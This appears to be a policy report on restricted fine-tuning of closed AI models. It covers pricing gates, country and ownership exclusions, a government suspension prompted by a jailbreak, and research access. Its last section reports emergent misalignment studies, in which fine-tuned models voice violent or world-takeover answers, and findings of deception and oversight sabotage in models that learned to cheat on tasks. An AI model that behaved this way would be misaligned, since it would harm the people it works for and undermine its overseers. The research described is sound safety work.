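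A law firm may well get better results from this than from a model it trained itself. But OpenAI chooses which professions to serve. An insurer with two million warranty claims can't fine-tune GPT-6 on them, so it will get a version specialized for car repairs only if OpenAI decides to build one.

OpenAI would not be favouring some customers over others if it stopped everyone outside the company from fine-tuning its models. A start-up and a bank would both have to go elsewhere, though the bank would probably cope better.

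The objection becomes much stronger if large customers can still negotiate. In its closing note, OpenAI announced the end of the self-serve platform but did not mention ending its Custom Model program, in which its staff train models for individual clients. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team, though it doesn't say whether this includes fine-tuned versions. As long as such routes stay open, the closure mainly affects customers too small to negotiate.

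## Invitation-only and high-price customization: safety measure or market segmentation

In late 2026, a company that wants to fine-tune a strong closed model can seek an invitation from Microsoft, hire OpenAI's staff or buy a subscription from Amazon. Most of these routes favour customers with money or good contacts. This could be a safety precaution, a way to earn more from large customers, or a result of the work's cost, and the sellers rarely explain which.

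### The offers that remain

Microsoft offers invitation-only fine-tuning of GPT-5 through Foundry, its cloud service for building AI applications. When the offer left its private trial in May 2026, Microsoft (2026) advertised stronger compliance guarantees and a contractual promise about reliability, but gave no safety reason for requiring approval. It told newcomers to request access through the model catalogue, but in its June documentation it directs them to their account team, the sales staff who look after a customer. A small firm therefore can't be sure where to apply or what would get it approved. No headline on Microsoft's Foundry blog from late September to early November 2026 mentions a change.

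The invitation has probably mattered more since October. Before then, Microsoft's customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 or o4-mini without one. Under Microsoft's June schedule, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were due to retire between 1 and 16 October, after which only existing customers could keep fine-tuning them. If Microsoft kept to that schedule and added no other models, GPT-5 is now the only closed OpenAI model that a new customer can fine-tune there. GPT-5 is due to retire on 6 February 2027.

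Microsoft's second restricted offer trains models on a company's own documents and working methods. *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced a private trial through Microsoft's engineers and promised to add the service to Microsoft's ordinary products later. The early customers were mostly large organisations, such as McKinsey, EY and Bristol Myers Squibb. Microsoft's human resources department, another early user, reported that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. Microsoft is reporting on its own product, but if outside customers get even part of this improvement, those who have to wait are at a disadvantage.

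OpenAI's Custom Models program goes much further than ordinary fine-tuning by giving "selected organizations" a team of OpenAI researchers who can change every step of the training. The client gets exclusive access to the resulting model. The program is meant for fields with at least billions of tokens of private data. Even at 200 tokens per claim, the two million warranty claims that Mo and colleagues used would come to only 400 million tokens, so a specialist firm with an unusually good dataset could still fall short.

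OpenAI's Custom Model program had attracted dozens of customers by April 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Announces New Fine-Tuning Features, Expands Custom Model Program*. OpenAI's description of the program still named GPT-4 in November 2025, so that description may be out of date.

The $10 million minimum for OpenAI's consulting work dates from July 2025, when The Information reported it, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

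Some small firms have gained access another way. OpenAI said it was selecting "a handful of startups" for the first round of its Pioneers Program and would help each one use reinforcement fine-tuning for its three most important tasks.

Anthropic's recent models are not on the public lists of trainable models. Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for models from several developers, offered only one Claude model for fine-tuning in July 2026, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Microsoft's catalogue included eight newer Claude models in June, but Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed no Claude models as trainable. Customers need approval even to send requests to Anthropic's strongest models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* refers anyone who wants to use Claude Mythos 5 to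 their Anthropic account team.

Amazon is more open with its own Nova models. Bedrock's list includes Nova Pro and the newer Nova 2 Lite, and lists no invitation requirement for either. Customers who want to customize further can subscribe to Nova Forge. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), they can start from checkpoints (snapshots of a partly trained model), mix their own data with Amazon's, and use reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader that runs on their own systems.

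AWS told CNBC that Forge would cost $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025). AWS's price page mentions an annual fee, but the amount appears only in the Forge console. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says subscribers also got early access to Nova 2 Pro, then among the strongest models in the Nova family.

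| Offer | Gate | Known price | Published criteria | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning (Microsoft) | Invitation | Charged by use | None | June 2026 |
| Frontier Tuning (Microsoft) | Private trial through Microsoft's engineers | None announced | None | June 2026 |
| Custom Models, GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Selection by OpenAI | None announced | Billions of tokens of private data | November 2025 |
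| Consulting, GPT-4o and others (OpenAI) | Large contract | At least $10 million, as reported | None beyond the reported minimum | July 2025 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic, on Bedrock) | None listed | Not in the list | None listed | July 2026 |
| Newer Claude models (Anthropic, on Bedrock) | Not on the list | None | None | July 2026 |
| Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | None listed | Not in the list | None listed | July 2026 |
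| Nova Forge (Amazon) | Annual subscription | $100,000 a year | Payment of the fee | December 2025 |

### How one gate can serve safety and revenue

In market segmentation, a seller separates buyers by how much they are willing to pay and offers each group different terms. This can give a developer a reason to keep small customers away from its strongest model even if serving them costs nothing and poses no danger.

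Suppose ten banks would each pay $10 million to fine-tune a developer's strongest model, or $1 million to fine-tune an older one. A thousand small firms would each pay $20,000 for the strongest model or $10,000 for the older one. If the developer offers the strongest model to everyone for $20,000, it earns $20.2 million. If it sells only to the banks, at $10 million each, it earns $100 million.

The developer could then add a cheap tier that offers the older model for $10,000. The small firms would pay $10 million in total. But a bank could also buy the cheap tier, getting a model worth $1 million to it for $10,000, a gain of $990,000. To keep the ten banks on the strongest model, the developer would have to match that gain by cutting each bank's price by $990,000, losing $9.9 million in total. The cheap tier would therefore add only $100,000 in revenue, and the developer might lose money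 on it after running costs.

Segmentation doesn't have to exclude anyone, though. If a developer could recognise the banks and quote every customer a separate price, it could charge the banks $10 million each and the small firms $20,000 each for the same model. It would earn $120 million and everyone would have access. Sales staff can negotiate prices like this for a few large clients, but a $20,000 sale may not justify their time.

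The same sales staff can also help with safety by checking who the customer is, asking what it plans to train, and cutting it off if it lies. A $10 million minimum would keep out a lone criminal with a stolen passport, but it would also keep out an honest two-person firm, and it might not stop a hostile government working through a front company. A developer concerned only with safety could therefore end up with much the same customers as one concerned only with revenue.

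### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the two purposes:

- Does the gate follow dangerous capability or contract size?
- Can a small applicant pass by meeting safety conditions?
- Do approved customers face extra monitoring?
- Does the gate loosen when the risk falls?

None of these criteria directly reveals a developer's motive, and a developer can want both safety and market segmentation. But an access restriction designed for safety should do well on most of them, and the developer should be able to show that it does.

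OpenAI's consulting minimum screens customers by contract size. The Custom Models program admits customers based on how much data they have, which is a poor guide to danger, since a billion tokens of work on viruses would deserve more caution than 400 million tokens about car repairs. Amazon charges a fee for earlier access to stronger models and more control over training.

Microsoft's restriction on fine-tuning GPT-5 follows capability to some extent, because Microsoft placed no such restriction on o4-mini, a smaller and older model trained by the same method. But a seller trying to earn more from large customers would also reserve its stronger model for them, so this difference doesn't show whether the motive is safety or revenue. Anthropic's policy looks most like a safety measure, because no public offer lets a customer fine-tune a recent Claude model by signing a larger contract. However,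 Anthropic may have private arrangements or may not want the business.

A small applicant cannot qualify for most of these programs just by being safe. It could have excellent security, have a harmless purpose and be willing to let the developer inspect everything, but still lack $10 million or a billion tokens. Microsoft may well let small firms with good safeguards fine-tune GPT-5, but it publishes neither its conditions nor a list of approved customers. OpenAI's Pioneers Program did admit start-ups, but OpenAI said it was looking for "high-value, applied use cases", which is a commercial criterion.

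Small companies can also buy access to Nova Forge. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists the start-ups Cosine AI and Nimbus Therapeutics among the early customers. The fee is a hundredth of OpenAI's reported minimum, so a well-funded start-up can afford it, but a university group or a solo developer probably cannot. Any safety conditions Amazon sets apply in addition to the fee.

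The best reason to consider the Custom Models program a safety measure is that OpenAI's own researchers work on the training, so they can see what goes into the model and stop if something looks wrong. This monitoring is close to what Shevlane proposed. OpenAI's description doesn't mention monitoring after the client starts using the model, but the contracts may include it.

In 2025, Microsoft's standard fine-tuning service rejected training data that contained too much hateful or violent material and tested the finished model for harmful responses before the customer could use it. The documentation on reinforcement fine-tuning lists no additional safety check for customers invited to train GPT-5. Microsoft pauses any reinforcement fine-tuning job when its cost reaches $5,000, which protects the customer from an unexpected bill but does little for safety. The customer can resume the job with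 no further limit on cost.

Providers may also be unable to inspect some customers' graders. When a customer uploads a grader to Microsoft, Microsoft can inspect its code or instructions, and grader code runs without network access. But Microsoft is also privately testing graders that run on the customer's own server and send back a score, and Amazon's Nova Forge lets customers run graders in their own environment. The provider may then see which answers scored highly but not the rule behind the scores. This would make it easier for a customer to hide that they were rewarding dangerous answers, so one would expect a safety-minded provider to add other checks. Neither company mentions any in its description of these graders.

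The last test needs a gate that stayed in place while the risk changed, and Microsoft's is the closest example. Microsoft announced gated access to GPT-5 and, in the same announcement, added two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6, to Foundry. If these models match GPT-5 in dangerous fields such as biology, the gate now prevents little harm, because an attacker could use them instead, and a seller concerned with safety should consider removing it. Microsoft made firmer commitments to approved customers when it moved from a private trial to gated availability, but it still decides whom to approve.

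Anthropic hasn't visibly loosened its position either. As of July 2026, Bedrock still listed no Claude model newer than Claude 3 Haiku for fine-tuning, though Haiku was more than two years old. If Anthropic were restricting models based only on how they compare with the frontier, it should have released a few more by then. But it might not have if it were judging absolute danger, since a model that can help a novice make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out.

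Amazon offers Nova 2 Lite on its ordinary list but had not added Nova 2 Pro by July. OpenAI's two offers can't be judged by this test, because the evidence for each comes from a single date.

On this evidence, the $10 million minimum and the Nova Forge fee are commercial terms, even if they also improve safety. Anthropic's restriction fits a safety explanation better than the others do, although it excludes even customers who could prove they were safe. For GPT-5, commercial segmentation seems somewhat more likely than safety, mainly because Microsoft advertised compliance and reliability and never mentioned danger. This inference is weak because it relies on what Microsoft didn't say, and Microsoft could overturn it by publishing its criteria.

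### Engineers, chips and trade secrets

Some of these services are expensive to provide, so an access restriction that fails the safety tests isn't necessarily a scheme to extract more money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI supplies engineers and has experts review and correct AI-generated answers to produce better training data. The article names Palantir and Accenture as competitors, and both also sell large projects to large organisations. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, an assumed but plausible figure, a $10 million minimum would pay for twenty engineers for one year, which may be ordinary for consulting.

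This explanation works less well for GPT-5. Microsoft's documentation describes how customers can prepare the data, write a grader, start the job and watch the scores themselves. It also provides sample datasets for medical and legal tasks. Customers might need help with their first project, but that is a reason to sell support separately rather than to require an invitation.

Computing capacity may be a better explanation. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to generate and grade many answers during training, and a large model needs more power for each one. Microsoft warns that fine-tuning jobs may queue, and it sells a cheaper tier that runs on idle capacity and can interrupt a job when other work needs the chips. Limiting invitations would keep demand for GPT-5 training manageable. Each deployed custom model also takes up capacity, and Microsoft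 charges by the hour to host it even if nobody uses it.

But a shortage explains only why Microsoft has to turn some customers away. It could choose customers by waiting list, published price or lottery, whereas inviting them through an account team favours those it already knows. In April 2026, Microsoft also expanded training of the smaller o4-mini, letting customers train it from more than 13 regions at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). That doesn't prove it had spare capacity for GPT-5, which may need different or more chips, but the shortage evidently didn't require Microsoft to keep all training restricted.

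Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A customer who can train a model learns things that an ordinary user can't, such as how quickly the model improves on a task and how the amount of reasoning changes as it improves. A rival might also try to train the model to write out reasoning that the developer normally hides, then use that text to improve its own system. This could make Anthropic and OpenAI reluctant to let customers they don't know fine-tune their newest models, even if they considered the safety risk small.

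Amazon sells access to early checkpoints of Nova for a fixed annual fee, although a rival could learn far more about how Amazon builds its models from these than from a finished model. Amazon may have less to lose because its models are less advanced, or it may rely on contracts and technical controls. Either way, the danger to trade secrets comes from competitors. An insurer that wants help with warranty claims is not going to build a rival to GPT-5, and a developer worried about its secrets could ask applicants about competing products without charging them $10 million.

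## Organizations excluded by country and ownership

Anthropic already turns away some possible rivals, whatever they offer to pay. Since September 2025 it has refused service, including fine-tuning, to organisations controlled by companies from China and other regions where it doesn't sell, even if those organisations operate elsewhere.

### How developers check where a customer is from

The simplest check is a list of countries. OpenAI lists those where it offers its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to its models. It may block anyone who uses the API from an unlisted country or offers it to people in one. OpenAI doesn't publish a list of excluded countries, but China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran are missing from the list of supported ones.

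Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits the same four places. An April 2026 version also omits thirteen countries on OpenAI's list, including Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which each have more than 100 million people. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's list is for the Claude app and may have changed since.

Users can disguise their location, so developers also look at documents and payments. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country, which presumably rules out the Russian passport that a user asked about in *Organization Verification Policy*. But OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a Russian living in Germany could probably use a German one.

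Anthropic accepts IDs from "most countries", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*, but warns that it may ban accounts created from unsupported locations. Location can also affect payment. In 2025, Anthropic told customers with failed cards to check that the billing address matched the card's country of origin and was in a supported location.

A Chinese company could pass all of these checks by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore with local staff and a local bank card. An ownership test is meant to identify such subsidiaries.

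### Anthropic's ownership rule

When Anthropic announced its ownership test on 4 September 2025, it said companies from restricted regions were still getting access, for instance through foreign subsidiaries. It therefore barred organisations if their ownership structures "subject them to control" from a region where it doesn't allow its products. Direct or indirect ownership of more than 50% counts as such control.

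Anthropic won't serve a software company in Singapore, a supported country, if a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60% of it. This applies even if the customer's staff and servers are in Singapore and it only wants Claude to sort invoices. The customer would probably also be excluded if two Shanghai companies each owned 30%, since together they would own more than half.

If the Shanghai company owns 40% of the firm and a Singaporean family owns the rest, the firm is below the threshold and should be able to use Claude. But a company can control a firm without owning most of it. If hundreds of small investors own the other 60% and the Shanghai company appoints most of the board, Anthropic could reasonably decide that it controls the firm and refuse the firm access.

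Indirect ownership can be just as hard to judge. If the Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore firm, multiplying the shares gives 36%. But the Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the general test would probably exclude the firm. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it calculates ownership through such chains or what it considers control below 50%.

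Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* makes the rule part of the contract by requiring customers to comply with the company's policy on supported regions and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the policy, so a firm with complicated ownership might start using Claude and lose access later.

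Anthropic gave two main reasons. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could serve a foreign military. The companies could also improve their own models by training them on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation, and then compete with American and allied firms.

Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that companies based in China already couldn't use Anthropic's commercial services, and that the new rule extended the ban to companies they own abroad. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that the rule could affect, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overstated the change by calling it the first time that a US AI company had limited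 sales to China, since the earlier ban already did so.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a different test, based on each user's nationality, on two Anthropic models that share the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organisations.

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking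 Fable to read some software and fix its flaws.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day, saying this was necessary to ensure compliance. It had no easy way to separate Americans from foreigners. Its identity check covers only a few uses and accepts driving licences, which generally don't prove nationality. A business account also provides little information about the employees who use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign staff could reach a restricted model indirectly through a company's internal tools. The firm described the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

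Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the shutdown frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that a broad group of experts criticised the government.

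Stamos can't speak for a whole industry, but his finding matches Anthropic's. The company had watched a demonstration of the jailbreak in which Fable found a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government may have had evidence it didn't share, but it gave Anthropic only a verbal account.

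Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

In late June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

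The directive restricted use, and there was no public offer to fine-tune either model. But a similar order could do more damage to customers who had fine-tuned a model, because they would lose that training as well as access to the model. A company that had only sent prompts to Fable could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, and adjust its prompts.

### Origin and conduct

A Singapore firm with a 60% owner in Shanghai can end its exclusion only by changing its owners. Anthropic doesn't offer to admit it if it improves its security, accepts an audit or keeps a clean record. A firm with American owners passes the ownership test even if its intentions are worse.

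The earlier formula for judging a screen, p·d·H > (1−p)·f·L, gives the harm this exclusion must prevent to be justified. Within the excluded group, the screen refuses every legitimate applicant, so f is 1. If it also stops every malicious applicant, so that d is 1, and 1% of the group is malicious, then stopping one malicious applicant must avert more than 99 times the loss from one wrongful refusal. If half of the malicious applicants get in through front companies, the threshold rises to 198 times. The exclusion might be justified for a model that could help a foreign military design cyberattacks, but it would not be for one that mainly helps companies sort invoices.

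The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, raised a related objection in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026). It asked who defines a "legitimate" user and how companies will treat researchers outside Western institutions fairly. It was writing about GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers only to selected users. The objection applies less well to exclusion by country, because Pakistan, India, Nigeria and Brazil are on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of supported countries. It has more force for a researcher in Ethiopia, because Anthropic's published arguments are about authoritarian governments that might exploit its models, and its only named example is China.

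The June directive was cruder still, since it would have treated a French cancer researcher at an American university the same as an engineer in the Chinese army. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed that users in allied countries could lose a frontier model overnight. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for access tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what people who are excluded can do about it.

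The best defence of an ownership test is that a company's good conduct may not be enough. The Singapore firm's managers may be honest, but the Chinese state can put pressure on the parent, which can replace the managers. An audit of the firm's past behaviour would not reveal that risk. With a closed model, the firm would have no weights to hand over, but the parent could tell it to hand over software it built with Claude. If the firm were allowed to fine-tune a model, the parent could also tell it to train the model for military work.

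Ownership is only a rough measure of this pressure. An American-owned manufacturer with factories in China also has a lot to lose if it defies the Chinese government, yet it passes Anthropic's test. Anthropic cited no case in which a customer was forced to hand something over. Such cases would probably be secret, so the risk may still be real, but without examples its size is hard to estimate.

Copying is a more concrete danger. Anthropic already forbids all its customers to train competing models with its services, but it can enforce this rule only if it discovers the copying, and its remedies are limited. Its contract appears to cap the damages either side can claim at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits. Anthropic could cut off a company that copied a valuable model and seek a court order, but the company might owe it very little. It therefore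 makes sense to have an ownership rule as well, to keep likely copiers out in advance.

This reasoning supports excluding subsidiaries of AI developers such as Alibaba, but not a hotel chain owned by a Chinese property company. A rule based on the owner's business would exclude fewer innocent firms, though Anthropic would have to investigate more owners.

A third defence is that developers have to obey sanctions and export controls, whether or not these are fair. Once the June directive arrived, Anthropic couldn't exempt a French researcher. But Anthropic adopted the ownership rule by choice, and the law doesn't fully explain the country lists either. If US law prevented Anthropic from serving Ethiopia, it should also have prevented OpenAI, which is American too.

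Anthropic also has a political aim. When it announced the rule, it said AI companies should ensure that the technology serves American and allied strategic interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). For someone who wants to slow China's AI industry, refusing a harmless Chinese-owned software firm may be part of the purpose, so neither better screening nor evidence that the firm is harmless would change their mind. The disagreement is then about whether private companies should impose sanctions on a country's businesses beyond what the law requires.

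### What an excluded organization can do

An organisation that Anthropic excludes can lawfully try another developer. A company in Ethiopia would be eligible under OpenAI's list of locations. So would the Singapore firm, because the list doesn't mention owners, but OpenAI's checks on businesses can include risk screening, so OpenAI could still refuse the firm.

The Shanghai owner could sell enough shares to fall below 50% and give up any other control. That is a drastic step, but it might make sense for a company whose product depends on Claude. The firm would still be excluded if the owner moved the shares to a friendly shareholder but kept control.

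If Anthropic bans an account by mistake, for instance because it misjudged the user's location, the user can appeal through a form. Organisations can also run or fine-tune open-weight models, many of them Chinese, subject to the models' licences. RUSI expects restrictions on closed models to push more countries towards these models and towards national projects such as SEA-LION in South-East Asia.

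A researcher in an excluded country could also work with a colleague in a supported one. The colleague can't lend out an OpenAI account, because OpenAI may block customers who offer access in unsupported countries. But the colleague could probably run the experiments and publish the results, as long as export law didn't restrict the work itself. Using a false address or someone else's ID would break the developers' rules, even if the research were harmless.

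Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish an exception to its country limits for universities or non-profits. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) offers safety researchers free credits, normally worth $1,000, but says Anthropic can't give API access to those in unsupported countries. The program doesn't include fine-tuning. *Researcher Access Program Application*, a form that appears to be OpenAI's, offers subsidised access and particularly welcomes researchers with few resources, but only from countries the API supports.

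Anthropic's larger program for scientists offers up to $50,000 in credits per project. Anthropic advertises that any researcher can apply, but its official rules exclude legal residents of China, Russia, Iran, Sudan, Myanmar and several other places. The exclusion is based on residence, so a Chinese doctoral student who is a legal resident of Canada can still apply. The rules don't exclude residents of Ethiopia either, so an Ethiopian biologist might win credits and then be unable to use them at home.

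Anthropic also checks whether each application to this program could contribute to biological harm, so it can examine what a researcher plans to do, at least for a program of this size. But the residence rule still applies, so a cancer researcher in Tehran can't qualify even with a harmless project.

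## What academic research loses when fine-tuning is restricted

A researcher who passes every location and ownership check may still be unable to fine-tune a strong closed model. Many projects lose little, because prompting is enough for them. But some researchers study how fine-tuning changes a model, which they can't do by prompting alone.

### The insecure code experiment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers involved killing people or taking over the world, although nothing like that appeared in the training data.

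Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, the team also trained a copy of the model on secure answers to the same requests for comparison. This copy did not show the misalignment, so the security flaws seem to have caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the measured size of the effect depends on the questions asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

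Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They had each model complete 240 sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but after training on insecure code it wrote about confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts in both training runs. Three other models did so in one of the two runs.

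An academic group that could afford only small open-weight models might therefore have found little. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers 2.1% to 4.8% of the time, depending on the prompt format, after training on insecure code, and almost never after training on secure code. Betley and colleagues also tested an open-weight model of this size, so they might have noticed the effect without GPT-4o, but it would have been easier to dismiss.

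Other training data affects smaller models more than insecure code does. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used data from the same experiment and produced rates between 16.67% and 35% in four models. These results show that small models can be useful for this research once someone knows what to look for, but they don't show which model is worst, because the percentages come from different questions and scoring rules.

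### What OpenAI's service made possible

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used OpenAI's service to compare two closed models with two open-weight ones. They trained each model on the secure and insecure code and had GPT-4o score its answers to eight open-ended questions, with 100 meaning fully aligned.

| Model | Weights | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
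|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code lowered all four scores, and GPT-4.1's fell the most. Secure code did not lower the GPT models' scores, but it lowered Qwen3's by 11 points, about a third of its drop after insecure code. A researcher who had only Qwen3 might conclude that harmless training is riskier than it is for GPT-4.1. However, the training method could explain the difference, because OpenAI's service adjusted all of a model's weights, while Costa and Vicente trained a small set of added weights for the Qwen models.

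Researchers can discover an effect like this through a fine-tuning service, but they usually can't explain it that way. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, could go further because they worked at OpenAI. They recorded GPT-4o's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break them down into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after training on bad data, then strengthened each one to see what it did. Strengthening one of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

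Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that with GPT-4o. Outsiders could have tested a simpler finding from the same paper, that further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein's work on prevention shows how a limited fine-tuning service restricts research. When they trained open-weight models, they saved a copy every few steps. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly misaligned, so stopping there would have avoided the problem. They couldn't get such copies of GPT-4o, so they made each training step much smaller, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. This result was still useful, and they could not have got it by prompting.

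Once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in January, researchers won't be able to repeat this work on closed models using the original models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which tests ways to reduce emergent misalignment, used GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI.

This research is still needed even though customers who can't fine-tune GPT-6 can't accidentally misalign it, because developers keep training their own models, and that can go wrong too. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused emergent misalignment. In models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment but more deception and more sabotage of oversight. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. Outsiders now have to take such findings on trust,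 and they may never hear about the ones a developer doesn't publish.

### What researchers say they need

Researchers complained about access long before OpenAI closed its service. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of the 12, all academics, said that access to models helped determine which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning and said that without a practical way to fine-tune them, "I basically won't be able to do the project". The largest open-weight models didn't solve the problem because they were too expensive and complicated to train.

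The papers show a similar divide. Almost 75% of the 19 papers on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their users want, involved fine-tuning. None of the 19 relied on a developer's API. Researchers had internal access to the model for 11 and used open-weight models for the other eight. Across all subjects, industry researchers had internal access for 26 of their 37 papers, and academics for one of their 18.

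This sample exaggerates the role of insiders, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. They also collected the papers in April 2023, four months before OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Academics may have avoided APIs then because the services weren't good enough. The later work on emergent misalignment suggests that they use better ones when they can get them.

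Besides permission to train, the interviewees wanted developers to explain how their fine-tuning services work and to keep old models available so that others could repeat experiments. OpenAI's service partly met the first request, since researchers could at least run the training, but the January shutdowns go against the second.

Some research questions don't need deep access to a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. When auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped them more than seeing inside the model did.

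When a dishonest developer could answer a query with the model's response to a different input, auditors who saw only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. For detecting lies by language models, 100 examples with access to one internal layer worked slightly better than 3,000 examples without it.

Goyal and colleagues did not include fine-tuning among their levels of access, but research on its effects is probably an extreme version of the dishonest developer case. A researcher could learn a lot about GPT-6 from a million prompts without directly observing how training on insecure code would change it.

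### Using a model and studying it

In mid-2026, people who work on AI safety debated online whether outside groups should press for "model access parity", meaning access to models as good as those the developers' own staff have. The essay that started the debate was mainly about using AI to speed up research. Its author worried that developers would stop releasing their best models or release them months late. It cited a forecast in which AI makes software research 84 times as fast for developers by February 2029, but only nine times as fast for outsiders who get the same models three months later. The author warned that these figures probably overstate the gap, and any such forecast is very speculative.

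The essay listed five possible causes of an access gap and ranked the lack of fine-tuning and similar techniques last. The author expected developers to train their models well for their own staff's work, which would also help outsiders doing similar work. Groups with different needs, such as policy researchers, could design test tasks and ask developers to train on them.

A commenter replied that using AI to do research is different from studying AI. The commenter argued that access for both matters about equally, but that fine-tuning and seeing a model's internals are much more important for studying AI.

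Research on emergent misalignment supports the commenter. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to find out what the training would do to it, not to make it a better assistant. A more capable model without a fine-tuning service would have been useless for that experiment.

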